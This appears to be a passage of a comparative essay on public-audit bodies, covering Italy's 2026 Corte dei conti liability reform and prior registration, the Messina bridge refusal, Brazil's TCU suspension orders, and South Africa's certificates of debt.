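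The wording comes from the law on the civil liability of judges. It suits people who apply rules to a file better than it suits surgeons, police officers using weapons or people buying shares. An investor can make a terrible decision without breaking any clear rule or getting any fact in the file wrong. The appeal judges in the Genoa case dealt with this problem by accepting a broad reading of the applicable law that includes medical guidelines. If courts apply the same reasoning to finance, professional standards of prudence might count too, but the statute doesn't say so.

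The law also gives officials ways to protect themselves in advance. For certain projects worth at least 1 million euros and linked to Italy's EU-funded recovery plan, a public body can ask the Corte dei conti for an opinion on a question of public accounting. Officials who follow the opinion cannot be found grossly negligent. If the court doesn't reply within 30 days, the law treats it as having agreed with the body's proposed solution, and the officials get the same protection. Court approval of an act before it takes effect can also protect them.

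Italian politicians have a separate safeguard. The court presumes that a politician adopted an act in good faith if technical or administrative managers proposed, endorsed or signed it and no one issued a formal opinion against it. A prosecutor can rebut this presumption with evidence, so Italian politicians, unlike French ministers, remain subject to the court. But a politician who obtains these managers' signatures has a strong defence.

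The limit on repayment applies unless the official caused the loss on purpose or made an illicit gain. If D is the proven loss and S is the official's gross annual pay, the most that a single official can owe is the smaller of two amounts:

min(0.30 × D, 2 × S)

The court uses the official's pay for the year the harmful conduct began, or for the year before or after. For someone who receives a fee or an allowance instead of a salary, the court uses twice that amount. The following figures are for an official who earns 70,000 euros.

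| Proven loss (euros) | 30% of the loss | Twice annual pay | Most the official owes | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 140,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| 300,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 30% |
| 1 million | 300,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 14% |
| 5 million | 1.5 million | 140,000 | 140,000 | 2.8% |

The salary limit applies once the loss exceeds about 6.7 times annual pay, which for this official is roughly 467,000 euros. Any further loss does not increase what the official owes. A member of the AI fund's board, on 200,000 euros a year, would reach the limit at a loss of 1.3 million euros, an amount the fund could lose in a single minor price movement.

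These amounts are maximums, and the court can still reduce the sum further, as it could before. It must also take into account any part the public body played in causing its own loss and any benefit the administration or the community gained from the official's conduct.

Anyone taking a post managing public money under the court's jurisdiction must now first buy insurance to cover losses they might cause through gross negligence. The insurer must take part in the court case. This should make the state more likely to collect what the court awards, since many officials could not afford to hand over two years' pay. But a negligent official may then lose little more than the premium. An insurer might encourage caution by charging more for badly run offices, although the law does not require this.

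In the most serious cases, the court can also suspend the official from managing public money for between six months and three years. The employer must then begin proceedings over the official's performance as a manager and move the official to study and research work in the meantime. For a well-insured official, this may be worse than the repayment order. But under the law, "every other effect" of the conviction ceases if the official voluntarily pays everything in the final judgment. That appears to include the suspension, so an insurer's payment could end it.

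The reform also makes the time limit for prosecutors, generally five years, run from the harmful event, regardless of when the administration or the court learned of the loss. The exception is deliberate concealment, where the official actively hid the loss or broke a duty to report it. Losses that emerge slowly, such as those on a bad 20-year investment, may surface too late for prosecutors to act.

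The 30% limit on what defendants can owe after a full trial also gives them less reason to settle. The shortened procedure that one of the Genoa doctors used lets defendants end a case early by paying part of the claim, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paradosso Corte conti* reports that the limit is making this procedure marginal. The reform instructs the government to create another form of early settlement, in which the accused could offer a percentage of the claim before the case reaches trial.

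### Does the limit deter too little?

The Corte dei conti's own judges have led the opposition to the reform. By early June 2026, four benches had suspended cases to ask the Constitutional Court whether parts of the reform were valid (Foà 2026, *Alla Corte costituzionale la responsabilità amministrativo contabile ridimensionata*).

| Date of referral | Bench | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2026 | Puglia regional section | The definition of gross negligence |
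| 23 April 2026 | Second central appeal section (Genoa case) | The limit on repayment and its use in pending cases |
| 12 May 2026 | Second central appeal section | The same |
| 21 May 2026 | Piedmont regional section | The compulsory reduction |

The judges in the Genoa case argue that capping a negligent official's repayment at 30% of the loss is unfair to taxpayers. The public body bears at least 70%, so citizens pay twice, once in taxes for a service they do not receive and again to cover most of the loss. The judges say this system rewards incompetent administrators.

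They also object that the law doesn't make clear whether the limit of 30% of the loss applies to all the defendants together or to each of them. In the Genoa case, the first reading would leave 405,000 euros to be divided among three doctors, while the second would limit each doctor's share to 405,000 euros or twice their pay. The doctor who appealed would probably owe 170,000 euros under either reading, on his own figures. But the doctor whom the regional court ordered to pay 135,000 euros might owe only about 40,000 under the first, if the court divided the reduced sum in the original proportions.

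The second reading also produces an odd result, because it helps the person most to blame. Suppose five officials cause a loss, with three responsible for 10% each, one for 30% and one for 40%. Only the last gets a compulsory reduction, from 40% to 30%. According to the referral, this conflicts with another rule in the same law, under which the court orders each official to pay for the part that official played. This objection is somewhat weaker for large losses, because all five would probably reach the limit of twice their pay.

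Critics also object that the limit applies to every case that had not reached a final judgment when the law took effect. Parliament justified the reform as a cure for the "fear of signing", officials' reluctance to approve useful acts because they might be held personally liable. But a lower penalty cannot change decisions officials have already made. For those cases, the reform only gives up money that the state might otherwise have recovered, and some public bodies had already entered such sums in their budgets. The budget office of the Chamber of Deputies raised this point while the bill was before Parliament.

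The referrals also cite the EU treaties, which require member states to protect EU money with measures that deter misuse. A recipient who breaks the conditions of an EU grant usually has to repay all of it. If an Italian official's negligence causes the breach, there is now a limit on the official's share of the repayment but not on the state's obligation.

The government's side has a strong argument for a limit, because the Constitutional Court suggested one itself. In judgment 132 of 2024, which upheld the temporary shield, the court told Parliament that it could consider a general maximum, with the administration bearing any loss above it. It added that judges' existing discretion to reduce awards was no reason to reject the idea, because only a limit set in advance would protect everyone. The official report accompanying the bill similarly described the limit as a reasonable ceiling on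 what negligent officials could owe.

In the same judgment, the court explained why the balance might need to change. Officials work with more rules, more overlapping authorities and fewer resources than they once did, and Parliament now expects them to deliver results as well as follow procedures. Parliament has to set liability low enough that officials don't protect themselves by doing nothing, but high enough that they still take care, and the right level may change over time. Italy had already capped health workers' liability at three years' pay in 2017.

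Opponents of the reform can also cite a precedent. In 2001 the Constitutional Court struck down a law of the province of Bolzano that limited negligent officials' liability to half a year's pay. The Court objected that the reduction was automatic and ignored what the official had done. That limit was a quarter of the new one, and it was set by a province, which has to respect the general principles of national law. Parliament has more freedom to change those principles. These differences make the precedent less damaging to the reform, although the national limit is automatic in much the same way.

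Foà, a legal scholar, is sympathetic to most of the objections but finds the Puglia referral weak. The Puglia bench had argued that the new definition of gross negligence accidentally frees doctors from liability. Foà replies that courts can read the definition more broadly, as the appeal judges did in April. He also asks whether Parliament, in setting the limit, has moved too far towards what the Constitutional Court called "underdeterrence".

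On these arguments, the retroactive rule is the hardest part to defend and the idea of a limit is the easiest. The exact figures are more debatable, because the court did not explain in its 2024 judgment why 30% is the right share, or why the same share should apply to a clerk who makes one bad mistake and a director who ignores warnings for years. The court had also suggested compulsory reductions for specific situations defined by law, but Parliament chose a flat rule.

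### Punishment and compensation

Italian courts also impose fines, which they treat separately from repayment. The regional court for Molise fined two officials over the insolvency of Pizzone, a small municipality. It ordered one to pay 24,000 euros and the other, a mayor elected in October 2021, to pay 4,765.65 euros. The mayor appealed, arguing among other things that the town's finances had collapsed long before he took office and that the temporary shield should protect him. The appeal judges held in the Corte dei conti's *Sentenza 30 settembre 2026, n. 159* (2026) that the January reform does not apply to fines for municipal insolvency. This makes sense because the new limit is partly a percentage of a proven loss, and a fine does not depend on the size of any loss.

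The reform reduces what officials pay for careless decisions, but it also introduced a fine that, unlike most liability rules, punishes delay. An official responsible for a procedure under the recovery plan can now be fined between 150 euros and two years' pay if they are to blame for the procedure running more than 10% over the set time.

A manager's liability for an investment depends more on luck under Italy's repayment rule than under France's system of fines. Suppose a manager buys 50 million euros of shares without the authority to do so, and the price rises. A French court could still fine the manager, because committing money without authority is an offence even if the state profits. An Italian repayment claim would fail because there was no loss. If the price instead fell by half, the Italian claim would start at 25 million euros, while the French fine for that offence still could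 not exceed one month's pay. To seek a heavier fine, the French prosecutor would have to prove one of the more serious offences.

Since January 2026, the two systems have become more alike for large losses. Once the salary limit applies, the amount an Italian official owes depends on pay and no longer on the size of the loss, much like the French ceiling. If the AI fund lost 10 billion euros and an Italian court found all five board members grossly negligent, each could owe up to 400,000 euros. Together they would repay up to 2 million euros, or 0.02% of the loss. In France, the court could fine the five a total of up to 500,000 euros for one serious offence, and the fines would be meant to punish them, not to compensate the fund.

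Italian liability does cover more parties. The French system covers only natural persons, while the Italian court can also pursue a company that provides a service to the administration, or a private recipient of public money who misuses it. The court might be able to pursue the supplier of the fund's AI model if it treated the contract as a service relationship. But the limit may apply to companies too, since the law refers to fees as well as salaries. On that reading, a supplier that charged 20 million euros a year could owe at most 40 million for a grossly negligent failure, which is far more than the board could pay but only 0.4% of a 10-billion-euro loss.

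## Stopping public spending: prior approval in Italy, suspension orders in Brazil

Since January 2026, an Italian official whose carelessness costs the state millions owes at most two years' pay. This gives Italy more reason to stop a bad decision before the money is spent. Its court of accounts can do so for certain government acts, which have no legal effect until the court approves them. In Brazil, spending goes ahead unless the Tribunal de Contas da União orders it to stop.

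### What the Italian court has to approve

The Italian constitution gives the Corte dei conti a prior check on the legality of government acts. If the court finds an act lawful, it adds its approval, the *visto*, and registers the act. The check once covered almost every ministerial decree. Since 1994 it has applied only to a fixed list, which includes:

- measures that follow a cabinet decision
- ministers' general directives and their appointments to senior management posts
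- spending plans, and the resolutions of interministerial committees that allocate funds
- decrees that change the state budget during the year
- central government contracts above the value at which EU procurement rules apply

The list also includes any act that an Italian official carries out on a minister's written order, so the act goes to the court before the spending starts. In Britain, a written ministerial direction lets the spending start, as it did with the Rwanda plan, and the auditor can only report on it.

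Laws and decree-laws are not on the list of acts that need prior approval. The government issues decree-laws with immediate force, and Parliament must then confirm them. A government with a safe majority can therefore avoid the check by putting a measure into a law. Ordinary share purchases by a state-owned investment company are not on the list either, although a ministerial decree setting the company's mandate could be.

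One of the court's offices has 30 days to approve an act or refer it to a panel of judges, which has another 30 days to decide. Both periods pause while the court waits for the ministry to answer questions. Under a law from 2000, an act takes effect if the court has not ruled within 60 days of receiving it. Waiting for answers can extend that limit by up to 30 days.

An ordinary case can take less than a month. A certificate from the Corte dei conti (2026) shows that the court received a decree from the infrastructure minister on 11 June 2026 and registered it on 6 July, 25 days later. The AI fund in the example would place about 170,000 orders in that time.

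### How registration protects officials

Registration also protects the officials who signed the act. Under the 1994 law, judges cannot find them grossly negligent for issuing it. Until this year the protection covered only the points that the court had considered. If the judges had checked the tender procedure but not the price, a prosecutor could still pursue an official over the price.

The Foti law, promulgated on 7 January 2026, removed that limit. Protection from liability now covers the whole act and the attached documents on which it logically and legally depends. An act that takes effect because the court ran out of time now also counts as registered for all purposes, including this protection.

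An official on 70,000 euros a year who signs a contract overpriced by 5 million euros could owe 140,000 euros for gross negligence if the contract was not registered. Registration means the official owes nothing unless a prosecutor proves intent, even if no judge opened the file.

This gives ministries an incentive to send the court long and complicated files shortly before the judges go on holiday. Judges who are short of time may also ask more questions or refuse approval more readily. For contracts under the EU-funded recovery plan, they can refuse only in a decision that gives reasons, and the court now checks the award of the contract, even a provisional one.

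Regions and local authorities can opt into the same check on their larger recovery-plan contracts by adopting a regional law or a rule in their statutes, after hearing the court's opinion. Opting in lets the court veto their contracts, but the protection from liability makes it attractive.

### When the government insists

A refusal is not always final. The minister can take the act to the cabinet, and if the cabinet decides it must go ahead, the case passes to the court's joint sections, a larger bench. If those judges also think the act is unlawful, they still register it "with reservation". The act then takes full effect, and the court reports it to Parliament.

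In a few cases the government cannot override a refusal, such as when the spending exceeds the budgeted sum or an appointment exceeds the number of authorised posts. The refusal then annuls the act.

Outside these exceptions, a determined cabinet can override the Italian veto, leaving it with little more effect than a British audit report. Parliament learns that the auditor thinks the act unlawful, and the governing majority decides whether to do anything about it. Overriding the veto is still politically awkward for ministers, who have to disregard an explicit finding of illegality in public and as a group.

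### The Messina Strait bridge

The most prominent recent refusal concerns a planned suspension bridge between Sicily and mainland Calabria. CIPESS, an interministerial committee for economic planning which Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni chairs, approved the project at a cost of 13.532 billion euros, according to CIPESS's *Esito della seduta del 6 agosto 2025* (2025). CIPESS (2025) explained in December that, besides the committee's vote, its resolutions need a finance ministry check, the signatures of its secretary and president, the court's approval and publication in the official gazette.

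The court refused its approval on 29 October 2025, 84 days after the vote, and published its reasons on 27 November. Landolfi, in *Strait Bridge, Court of Auditors*, reports breaches of European environmental and procurement rules. Prima Pagina News (2025) also reports that an opinion from the transport regulator was missing.

| Ground of refusal | What was wrong | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
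| EU habitats directive | The government had not properly investigated or justified its claim that an overriding public interest outweighed damage to protected sites | The cabinet approved a new resolution on this point in August |
| EU procurement directive | The government had revived a contract from the 2000s with substantial changes and no new tender | The European Commission reportedly cleared the contract in August |
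| Italian rules on tolls | The transport regulator had given no opinion on the toll plan | The regulator issued an opinion on the project in May |

None of these grounds concerns whether Italy needs a bridge. In November the court also refused to approve a change to the agreement between the infrastructure ministry and Stretto di Messina, the company that holds the concession. L'Indipendente's *Dalla Corte dei Conti una nuova bocciatura al Ponte sullo Stretto* (2025) says this refusal was closely tied to the first and blocked the administrative and financial commitments the project needed.

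The October decision infuriated ministers. Matteo Salvini, the infrastructure minister, called it a political choice and promised to press on. But the government chose to correct the faults rather than ask for registration with reservation. That meant starting again almost from the beginning and set the project back eight months, according to Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025). Registration with reservation would not have fixed a breach of EU law, and the judges could have referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

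The government also considered limiting the court's check to the CIPESS resolution on the bridge's finances, leaving out related acts, according to a draft decree-law reported in January in Prima Pagina News' *Ponte sullo Stretto, bozza dl* (2026). Foà (2026), in *Lo schema di decreto-legge per il Ponte sullo Stretto*, objected that the body under audit was limiting its auditor's powers. The stated purpose of the decree-law that reached Parliament was to comply with both refusals. A dossier from the Senato della Repubblica shows that the decree-law also moved 2.787 billion euros, about a fifth of the bridge's cost, from 2026-29 to 2030-34. The Senato's explanatory report confirms that the new CIPESS resolution must go to the court.

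The transport regulator gave its opinion in May (Autorità di regolazione dei trasporti 2026). On 4 August the regional news site StrettoWeb reported the Commission's clearance and the cabinet's new resolution on the public interest (Calabrò 2026, *Ponte sullo Stretto, svolta decisiva*). By October the state's senior advisory body on public works had also unanimously approved the project.

Pietro Ciucci, the head of the bridge company, then said that it had dealt with all the court's objections and that he expected a CIPESS vote that month (Calabrò 2026, *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci a StrettoWeb*). Salvini expected the court's answer by November (Calabrò 2026, *Ponte sullo Stretto, Salvini fissa la scadenza*). But on 16 November 2026 the project was still on standby, which Spadaro (2026), in *Mentre il Ponte sullo Stretto è in stand by, l'Australia sceglie Webuild*, contrasted with the success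 abroad of Webuild, the construction company that hopes to build the bridge.

The refusal has therefore delayed a 13.5-billion-euro project for more than a year and made ministries produce documents they had skipped. It is unclear whether it has saved any money. A cheaper or safer contract would count in the court's favour, but the delay has costs too, and if the bridge eventually goes ahead on the same terms, the refusal will mainly have improved its legal documentation.

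The power to stop a project of this size also makes the judges worth influencing. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Dal decreto alla bocciatura della Corte dei conti* reports that in June 2026 prosecutors in Rome were investigating alleged attempts to steer the judges' decision on the August resolution. Ciucci distanced himself from the inquiry. If anyone did try to secure an approval, they failed. There is less to gain from influencing an auditor who can only publish a report, though a favourable report on a failing programme would still have some value.

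### The Brazilian tribunal's two tests

Brazil's tribunal can suspend an act on its own initiative or on request, for example from its own auditors, without waiting for ministries to send it their decisions. The request often comes from the prosecutors attached to the tribunal, who have their own chief and can bring cases to it.

The power is in article 276 of the tribunal's internal rules. Two conditions must hold, which Brazilian lawyers still call by their Latin names:

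- *Fumus boni iuris*, literally "the smoke of a good right", means a plausible legal case. The tribunal does not need proof of an irregularity at this stage, only serious signs of one.
- *Periculum in mora*, danger in delay, means that waiting for the final judgment could seriously harm the treasury or the public interest, or make the judgment useless because the money has gone.

The full bench can issue the order, and so can the rapporteur, the member in charge of the case. A rapporteur can act without hearing the other side first, but must put the order before the full bench at its next session. In some circumstances, such as a recess, the tribunal's president can also issue the order. The tribunal's members have the title of minister, although they do not belong to the government.

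The body affected then has up to 15 days to respond, or up to five working days if the rapporteur prefers to hear it before deciding. Under Brazil's 2021 procurement law, a public body whose tender the tribunal has suspended has ten working days to supply information. The tribunal must then decide the case within 25 working days, which it can extend once by the same period. A suspension could thus last 60 working days, about three months, even if everyone meets these deadlines. The tribunal must also explain how the public will get an essential service in the meantime.

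### Acts, contracts and the role of Congress

Article 71 of the Brazilian constitution describes a slower and more deferential procedure. If the tribunal finds that a public body has acted illegally, it sets a deadline for the body to correct the act. If the body does nothing, the tribunal can halt the act and inform both houses of Congress.

For contracts, the decision goes first to Congress, which can halt the contract and ask the government to take the necessary steps. The tribunal decides only if neither Congress nor the government acts within 90 days. The distinction protects companies that have already signed and reserves politically important decisions for elected members.

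The constitution does not expressly mention emergency suspension orders, but in 2003 the Supreme Court recognised that the tribunal has a general precautionary power. It reasoned that a body with a duty to prevent losses must also have the means to keep its final decisions from becoming pointless. In 2001 the court had held that the tribunal could not annul a contract itself but could order the public body to do so.

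Together these rulings leave Congress with less control over contracts than article 71 seems to give it. A ministry ordered to annul a contract is in much the same position as one whose contract the tribunal has annulled. Critics can fairly object that the tribunal does indirectly what the constitution stops it from doing directly. The tribunal's defenders can reply that 90 days is a long time to keep paying under an unlawful contract.

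A tender is an act, so the tribunal can stop it on its own authority. Once the state has signed a contract, stopping the purchase is legally harder, and the supplier may be entitled to compensation.

The tribunal can also punish people afterwards. It can order an official to repay a loss in full, plus a fine of up to the same amount, and can impose smaller fines for serious irregularities that caused no loss. In grave cases it can bar someone from senior posts in the federal administration for five to eight years. It can also exclude a company that committed fraud from federal tenders for up to five years. The government can enforce the tribunal's payment orders like court judgments, without having to prove the debt again.

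### The freeze on student grants

In January 2025 the tribunal froze 6 billion reais of Pé-de-Meia, a federal programme that pays low-income pupils to stay in secondary school. About 3.9 million pupils receive 200 reais a month during the school year. They also receive 1,000 reais for each year they pass, but can withdraw that money only when they finish school. The freeze covered nearly half of the programme's annual cost of about 12.5 billion reais.

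The dispute was about where the money came from. The payments go through a fund that is legally private, though the federal government puts money into it and a state bank, Caixa Econômica Federal, manages it. Some of the government's money had come from two public funds that guarantee student loans and other credit. The tribunal's auditors found that these transfers had bypassed the Treasury's central account and the federal budget, and therefore the limits on total spending.

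Lucas Rocha Furtado, a prosecutor attached to the tribunal, asked for a suspension. The rapporteur, Augusto Nardes, granted it on Friday 17 January and ordered the bank to block the money. According to Brasil de Fato, the full bench unanimously upheld the order five days later. It also barred the education ministry from using the two funds again unless the money first went through the Treasury account and the budget.

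The government's lawyers appealed. They denied any illegality and argued that suddenly losing 6 billion reais would irreparably disrupt the programme and its students. They asked the tribunal to reverse the order or, failing that, to postpone its effects until 2026 and allow 120 days to prepare a plan.

On 12 February, after a 26-day freeze, the tribunal released the money and gave the government the 120 days it had asked for to bring the programme into line with the budget rules. An audit report could have pointed out the same problem, but ministers might have spent years discussing it.

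The tribunal's change also suggests that its first order was too broad. The students had done nothing wrong, and the harm from stopping their grants was at least as urgent as the harm to the budget. Setting a deadline in January, instead of freezing the money, might have achieved the same correction, although the threat of losing 6 billion reais probably made the government more willing to comply.

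The order worked because the tribunal could apply it to the bank that held the money, without having to identify a guilty official or persuade the ministry to stop paying.

### An energy auction the tribunal did not stop

A much larger case in 2026 ended in a refusal. The energy ministry was buying reserve capacity by promising power stations a fixed income for being ready when demand peaks or reservoirs run low. Bidders competed by offering discounts from a ceiling price.

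On 10 February 2026 the electricity regulator approved price ceilings of 1.2 to 1.6 million reais per megawatt per year for the main auction. Three days later, after criticism, the ceilings were raised to as much as 2.9 million reais. The tribunal's energy auditors found no clear technical justification for the increase of up to 80% and opened a case.

They nevertheless advised against stopping the auction. They had too little time to check the figures, and the national grid operator had warned that a delay could leave the country short of power in the coming years. They also feared that a forceful intervention might drive away some of the few bidders. The rapporteur, Jorge Oliveira, accepted this advice on 17 March, the day before the auction.

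As the auditors had feared, the ministry bought 18.98 gigawatts at an average discount of only 5.52%. In a second auction on 20 March, for half a gigawatt, the average discount was 50.14%. Together, the two auctions committed electricity consumers to paying an estimated 516.67 billion reais over contracts of up to 15 years. One percentage point off the price would save about 5 billion reais, nearly as much as the whole Pé-de-Meia freeze.

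Furtado, who had brought the student grants case, asked the tribunal to suspend the process. In ruling 925/2026, of 15 April, the Tribunal de Contas da União applied the two tests to the request:

| Test | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible legal case | Met, in the auditors' view | Weak methods behind the ceiling prices, restrictive tender conditions and little competition |
| Danger in delay | Not met yet | The ministry was not due to confirm the winners until 21 May, so nothing irreversible would happen at once |

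The bench unanimously refused the suspension but found the complaint partly justified. It sent auditors to inspect the ministry, the regulator, the grid operator and the state energy research company. The auditors wanted to finish by 29 April, the day before the results of the checks on winning bidders were due.

One member, Bruno Dantas, praised the ministry for resisting further delay but raised a new concern about "paper generators". These are companies that win huge contracts without power stations, enough capital or the technical staff to build anything. Some had won contracts in a 2021 emergency auction and failed to deliver. At his suggestion, the tribunal told its auditors to examine the winners' ownership, finances and past performance.

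The tribunal refused in March because it thought it was too late to stop the auction safely, and in April because it thought there was still time to wait. Each decision is defensible on its own, but an auditor who applies both arguments in turn may never find the right time to intervene, particularly since suspension becomes harder once the contracts are signed.

The comparison with Pé-de-Meia also shows that the size of the sum does not alone determine whether the tribunal suspends spending. The tribunal froze 6 billion reais of grant money within days but declined to suspend energy commitments 86 times as large. The grant money was already leaving the account, while the energy contracts were still five weeks from confirmation. The alternative to the auction was also unclear, because the grid operator had listed possible substitutes, such as imports from Argentina and Uruguay, without giving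 their costs or capacity.

### Stops that need no court

An audit office can delay spending without being a court. Like Italian registration, the British auditor's check on releases from the Consolidated Fund tests only legality. But the British check covers money released in bulk, while the Italian court examines individual decrees or contracts. The British check also doesn't protect officials from later criticism.

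English local auditors, mostly private accounting firms, can issue advisory notices, which replaced surcharge. They can do this if a council has made, or is about to make, a decision that would lead to unlawful spending, or if it is starting an unlawful course of action that would probably cause a loss. The council must then reconsider. If it still wants to go ahead, it must give the auditor up to 21 days' written notice, with the length set by the auditor.

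During those three weeks the auditor can ask a court to rule on whether the decision is legal. The auditor can therefore pause the decision, but a judge decides whether to ban it, which avoids the complaint that a single auditor acts as both investigator and judge.

The United States goes further by making the stop automatic. A company that thinks a federal agency ran a tender unfairly can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, the agency generally may not award the contract once the office has notified it of the protest. If the agency has already awarded the contract, it must suspend the work, provided the notice arrives within ten days of the award or five days of a required debriefing, where the agency explains its choice to a losing bidder.

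The Government Accountability Office then has 100 days to decide. Its decision is only a recommendation, though agencies usually follow it. An agency can override the stay by finding in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow waiting. If the contract has already been awarded, the agency can instead find that continuing the work is in the country's best interests.

The stay begins without anyone applying tests like Brazil's, so it is fast and hard to influence, but also easy to exploit. A company that holds the current contract and has lost the new tender may earn another 100 days of income by protesting. Brazil's method requires more work from the auditor, and its mistakes are more likely to be failures to act in time.

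The American stay also depends on a rival with a reason to complain. That works for tenders, where the losing bidders know what they have lost, but when a fund buys shares on an exchange, there is usually no losing bidder to protest.

### Does an auditor who can stop spending become a manager?

Brugarino (2025), in *Ponte sullo Stretto bocciato dalla Corte dei Conti*, quotes Meloni's complaint that the refusal was yet another judicial "invasion" of the choices of government and Parliament. The underlying objection is serious, because an auditor who can veto an act shares in the decision, but voters cannot remove the auditor if it turns out badly. The auditor also has to judge something it approved when it later audits the results.

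INTOSAI's Lima Declaration of 1977, the founding statement of principles for public auditors, says that prior checks can prevent damage but create too much work and blur responsibility.

Meloni's version of the objection is only partly convincing. The court did not reject the bridge as a bad investment, and EU procurement rules bind Italy whatever its government prefers. The missing opinion from the transport regulator was a plain omission. The habitats ground gives her objection more support. To find that the government had given inadequate reasons for an overriding public interest, the judges needed some view of what adequate reasons would be, which is close to weighing the reasons themselves.

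The Brazilian energy case supports the objection better. In 2025 the tribunal warned the ministry that slow procedures could endanger the purchase of reserve power. In March 2026 its rapporteur let the auction proceed despite doubts about the prices. A month later the tribunal had to assess the result of a process it had hurried along and declined to stop. Its members may have judged the auction fairly, but they had a reason not to conclude that someone should have halted it in March. Congress also chooses six of the tribunal's nine members, so the tribunal's interventions can look political even when they are legally sound.

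In Italy the conflict is more formal, because approval limits what the court can do later. If the court registers a contract that proves disastrous, its prosecutors can no longer accuse the officials of gross negligence in signing it. This is fair to officials, who should be able to rely on a judge's approval. But the court gives up most of its power to punish for every act it approves, and since January that includes acts that count as approved because the court missed a deadline.

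In Britain, the National Audit Office both approves payments from the Consolidated Fund and audits the fund's accounts. This is a mild form of the problem, because the office only confirms that Parliament has authorised each sum, and so has little to defend in the later audit.

The usual remedy is to give the two tasks to different people. At present, one central section of the Corte dei conti approves government acts and other sections try officials. The January law requires the Italian government to reorganise the court within a year into sections that can each advise, approve, report and judge. Magistrates will rotate through all the functions of their section. Prosecutors will not be allowed to become judges, and each section will divide its work among separate panels. But unless the new decrees rule it out, a magistrate could approve a contract one year and, after a rotation, sit in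 the section that hears a case about it the next.

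## South Africa's audit office: reports first, sanctions if they are ignored

The Italian and Brazilian courts of accounts can intervene without waiting to see whether officials act on a critical report. South Africa's Auditor-General must first warn an official, and can demand repayment only if the official fails to act. In effect, South Africa kept British-style reporting and made officials who ignore it personally liable for repayment.

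INTOSAI Journal traces the change to years of worsening audit results and a lack of consequences for people who mismanaged public money. The public, the press and parliamentary committees called for an office that could do more than report. SAnews' *New audit law to hold accounting officers liable* (2018) reports that when the president signed the new law in November 2018, the then Auditor-General, Kimi Makwetu, said it would let his office hold accounting officers to account. Accounting officers are the administrative heads of departments and municipalities.

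### From audit finding to personal debt

The process starts when an audit finds a material irregularity, which the Government Gazette defines as a legal wrong that has caused or is likely to cause serious loss or harm. One such wrong is a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to look after other people's money or property loyally and carefully.

A bad result alone is therefore not a material irregularity. A South African auditor could act if the AI fund had bought assets that the law prohibited, but not if it had lost 10 billion euros in a market crash while following its mandate and the law.

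The Auditor-General of South Africa set out the steps in regulations that took effect with the act in April 2019. The regulations set only a few deadlines and leave most to the Auditor-General.

| Step | What the Auditor-General does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the accounting officer about the irregularity and asks what the officer has done about it | Notice goes out at once; the Auditor-General sets the date for a reply |
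| Recommendation | States in the audit report what the officer should do | Set in the audit report |
| Binding remedial action | Orders the officer to act and, if the state lost money, to recover it from the person responsible | Set by the Auditor-General |
| Warning of a certificate of debt | Gives the officer the reasons and the amount | 20 days for a written reply |
| Hearing | Invites the officer to address an advisory committee | Set by the Auditor-General |
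| Certificate of debt | Requires the officer to repay the loss | In the first case, interest ran from 30 days after delivery |

An officer cannot delay the process by not replying. If the officer does not reply to the first notice in time, the Auditor-General may assume that the officer has taken no appropriate steps. An officer who ignores the 20-day deadline may be treated as having no objection to the certificate.

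The process is still slow. Thomas Mamogwe, a manager in the audit office, told provincial legislators that the office usually makes recommendations in the first year, takes binding action in the second, and can issue a certificate of debt only after that (Qoyo (2026), in *AGSA warns against reliance on certificates of debt for municipal accountability*). The AI fund manager would place 5 million orders in those two years.

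The Auditor-General can also refer a suspected irregularity to another public body, such as the police. One reason to do so is that the other body is better placed to investigate. That body must report on its progress and explain any delays, but the regulations set no deadline for it to finish.

Where a board runs a public body, its members can be jointly and severally liable for the loss, as the Westminster politicians were. This is much harsher than Italy's limit of two years' pay. But members become liable by failing to carry out an order, so a board that makes a serious effort to recover the money should not be liable, even if the original decision was terrible.

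The hearing gives the officer some protection. A person with a law degree chairs the advisory committee, which must also include a registered auditor. But the Auditor-General appoints and pays the committee's members, investigates the case and makes the final decision. Critics of the English surcharge objected to much the same mix of roles.

### The water tankers of Ngaka Modiri Molema

The office has issued one certificate of debt, to Allan Losaba, the municipal manager of the Ngaka Modiri Molema district in North West province.

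In June 2018 the district hired a company to deliver water by tanker during a drought. The Dullah Omar Institute, a South African centre for constitutional law, reports that auditors found the company was overbilling and issued a notice of a material irregularity. Later audits found that the company had claimed too many hours and kilometres in three consecutive financial years. The accounting officer acknowledged the findings but neither introduced effective controls nor recovered the money.

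The current Auditor-General, Tsakani Maluleke, issued the certificate in October 2025, according to EWN's *AG office reaches milestone after first certificate of debt issued* (2025), and announced it on 14 November. Engineering News' *AG holds municipal accounting officer personally responsible for case of financial mismanagement* gives the amount as 4,616,074.66 rand (about 230,000 euros at the time) plus interest. The certificate came more than seven years after the district hired the company.

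The certificate makes Losaba liable for failing to recover money that a contractor had overcharged. Business Day's *Auditor-general battles R518m in outstanding municipal audit fees as distress deepens* (2025) reports that he was repeatedly advised to recover it. Punishing him for this is reasonable, but the Dullah Omar Institute points out that the law places nearly all the burden on administrators. Mayors and councillors influence appointments and purchasing but usually escape liability.

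The mayor also has to collect the debt. The institute warns that this could be slow, because even after winning in court, South African creditors often have to seize property or negotiate long repayment plans. A mayor may be reluctant to bankrupt a manager who followed political instructions.

Other irregularities are resolved without a certificate. In March 2017 the Department of Basic Education paid in advance for bulk materials and did not receive their full value. The audit office notified the department of the irregularity in July 2021. By March 2023, 20 months later, the department had recovered 21.6 million rand, nearly five times the sum on Losaba's certificate (Auditor-General of South Africa, 2024).

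A third case shows how referral can prolong the process. In September 2024 auditors found contaminated water, burning waste and wandering livestock at a landfill in the city of Mangaung. They notified the accounting officer in February 2025. When the officer took no appropriate action, the audit office referred the case in September to the national environment department, which passed it to a provincial one. The investigation was still going on when the office published its municipal report in June 2026.

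### Cases resolved and money recovered

That report, the Auditor-General of South Africa's *Consolidated General Report on Local Government Audit Outcomes*, gives these totals for municipalities since April 2019. A case can appear in more than one row.

| Stage | Municipal cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Material irregularities identified | 516 | 100% |
| Resolved | 261 | 51% |
| Office has used its stronger powers or is deciding whether to | 158 | 31% |
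| Certificate process begun but not finished | 3 | 0.6% |
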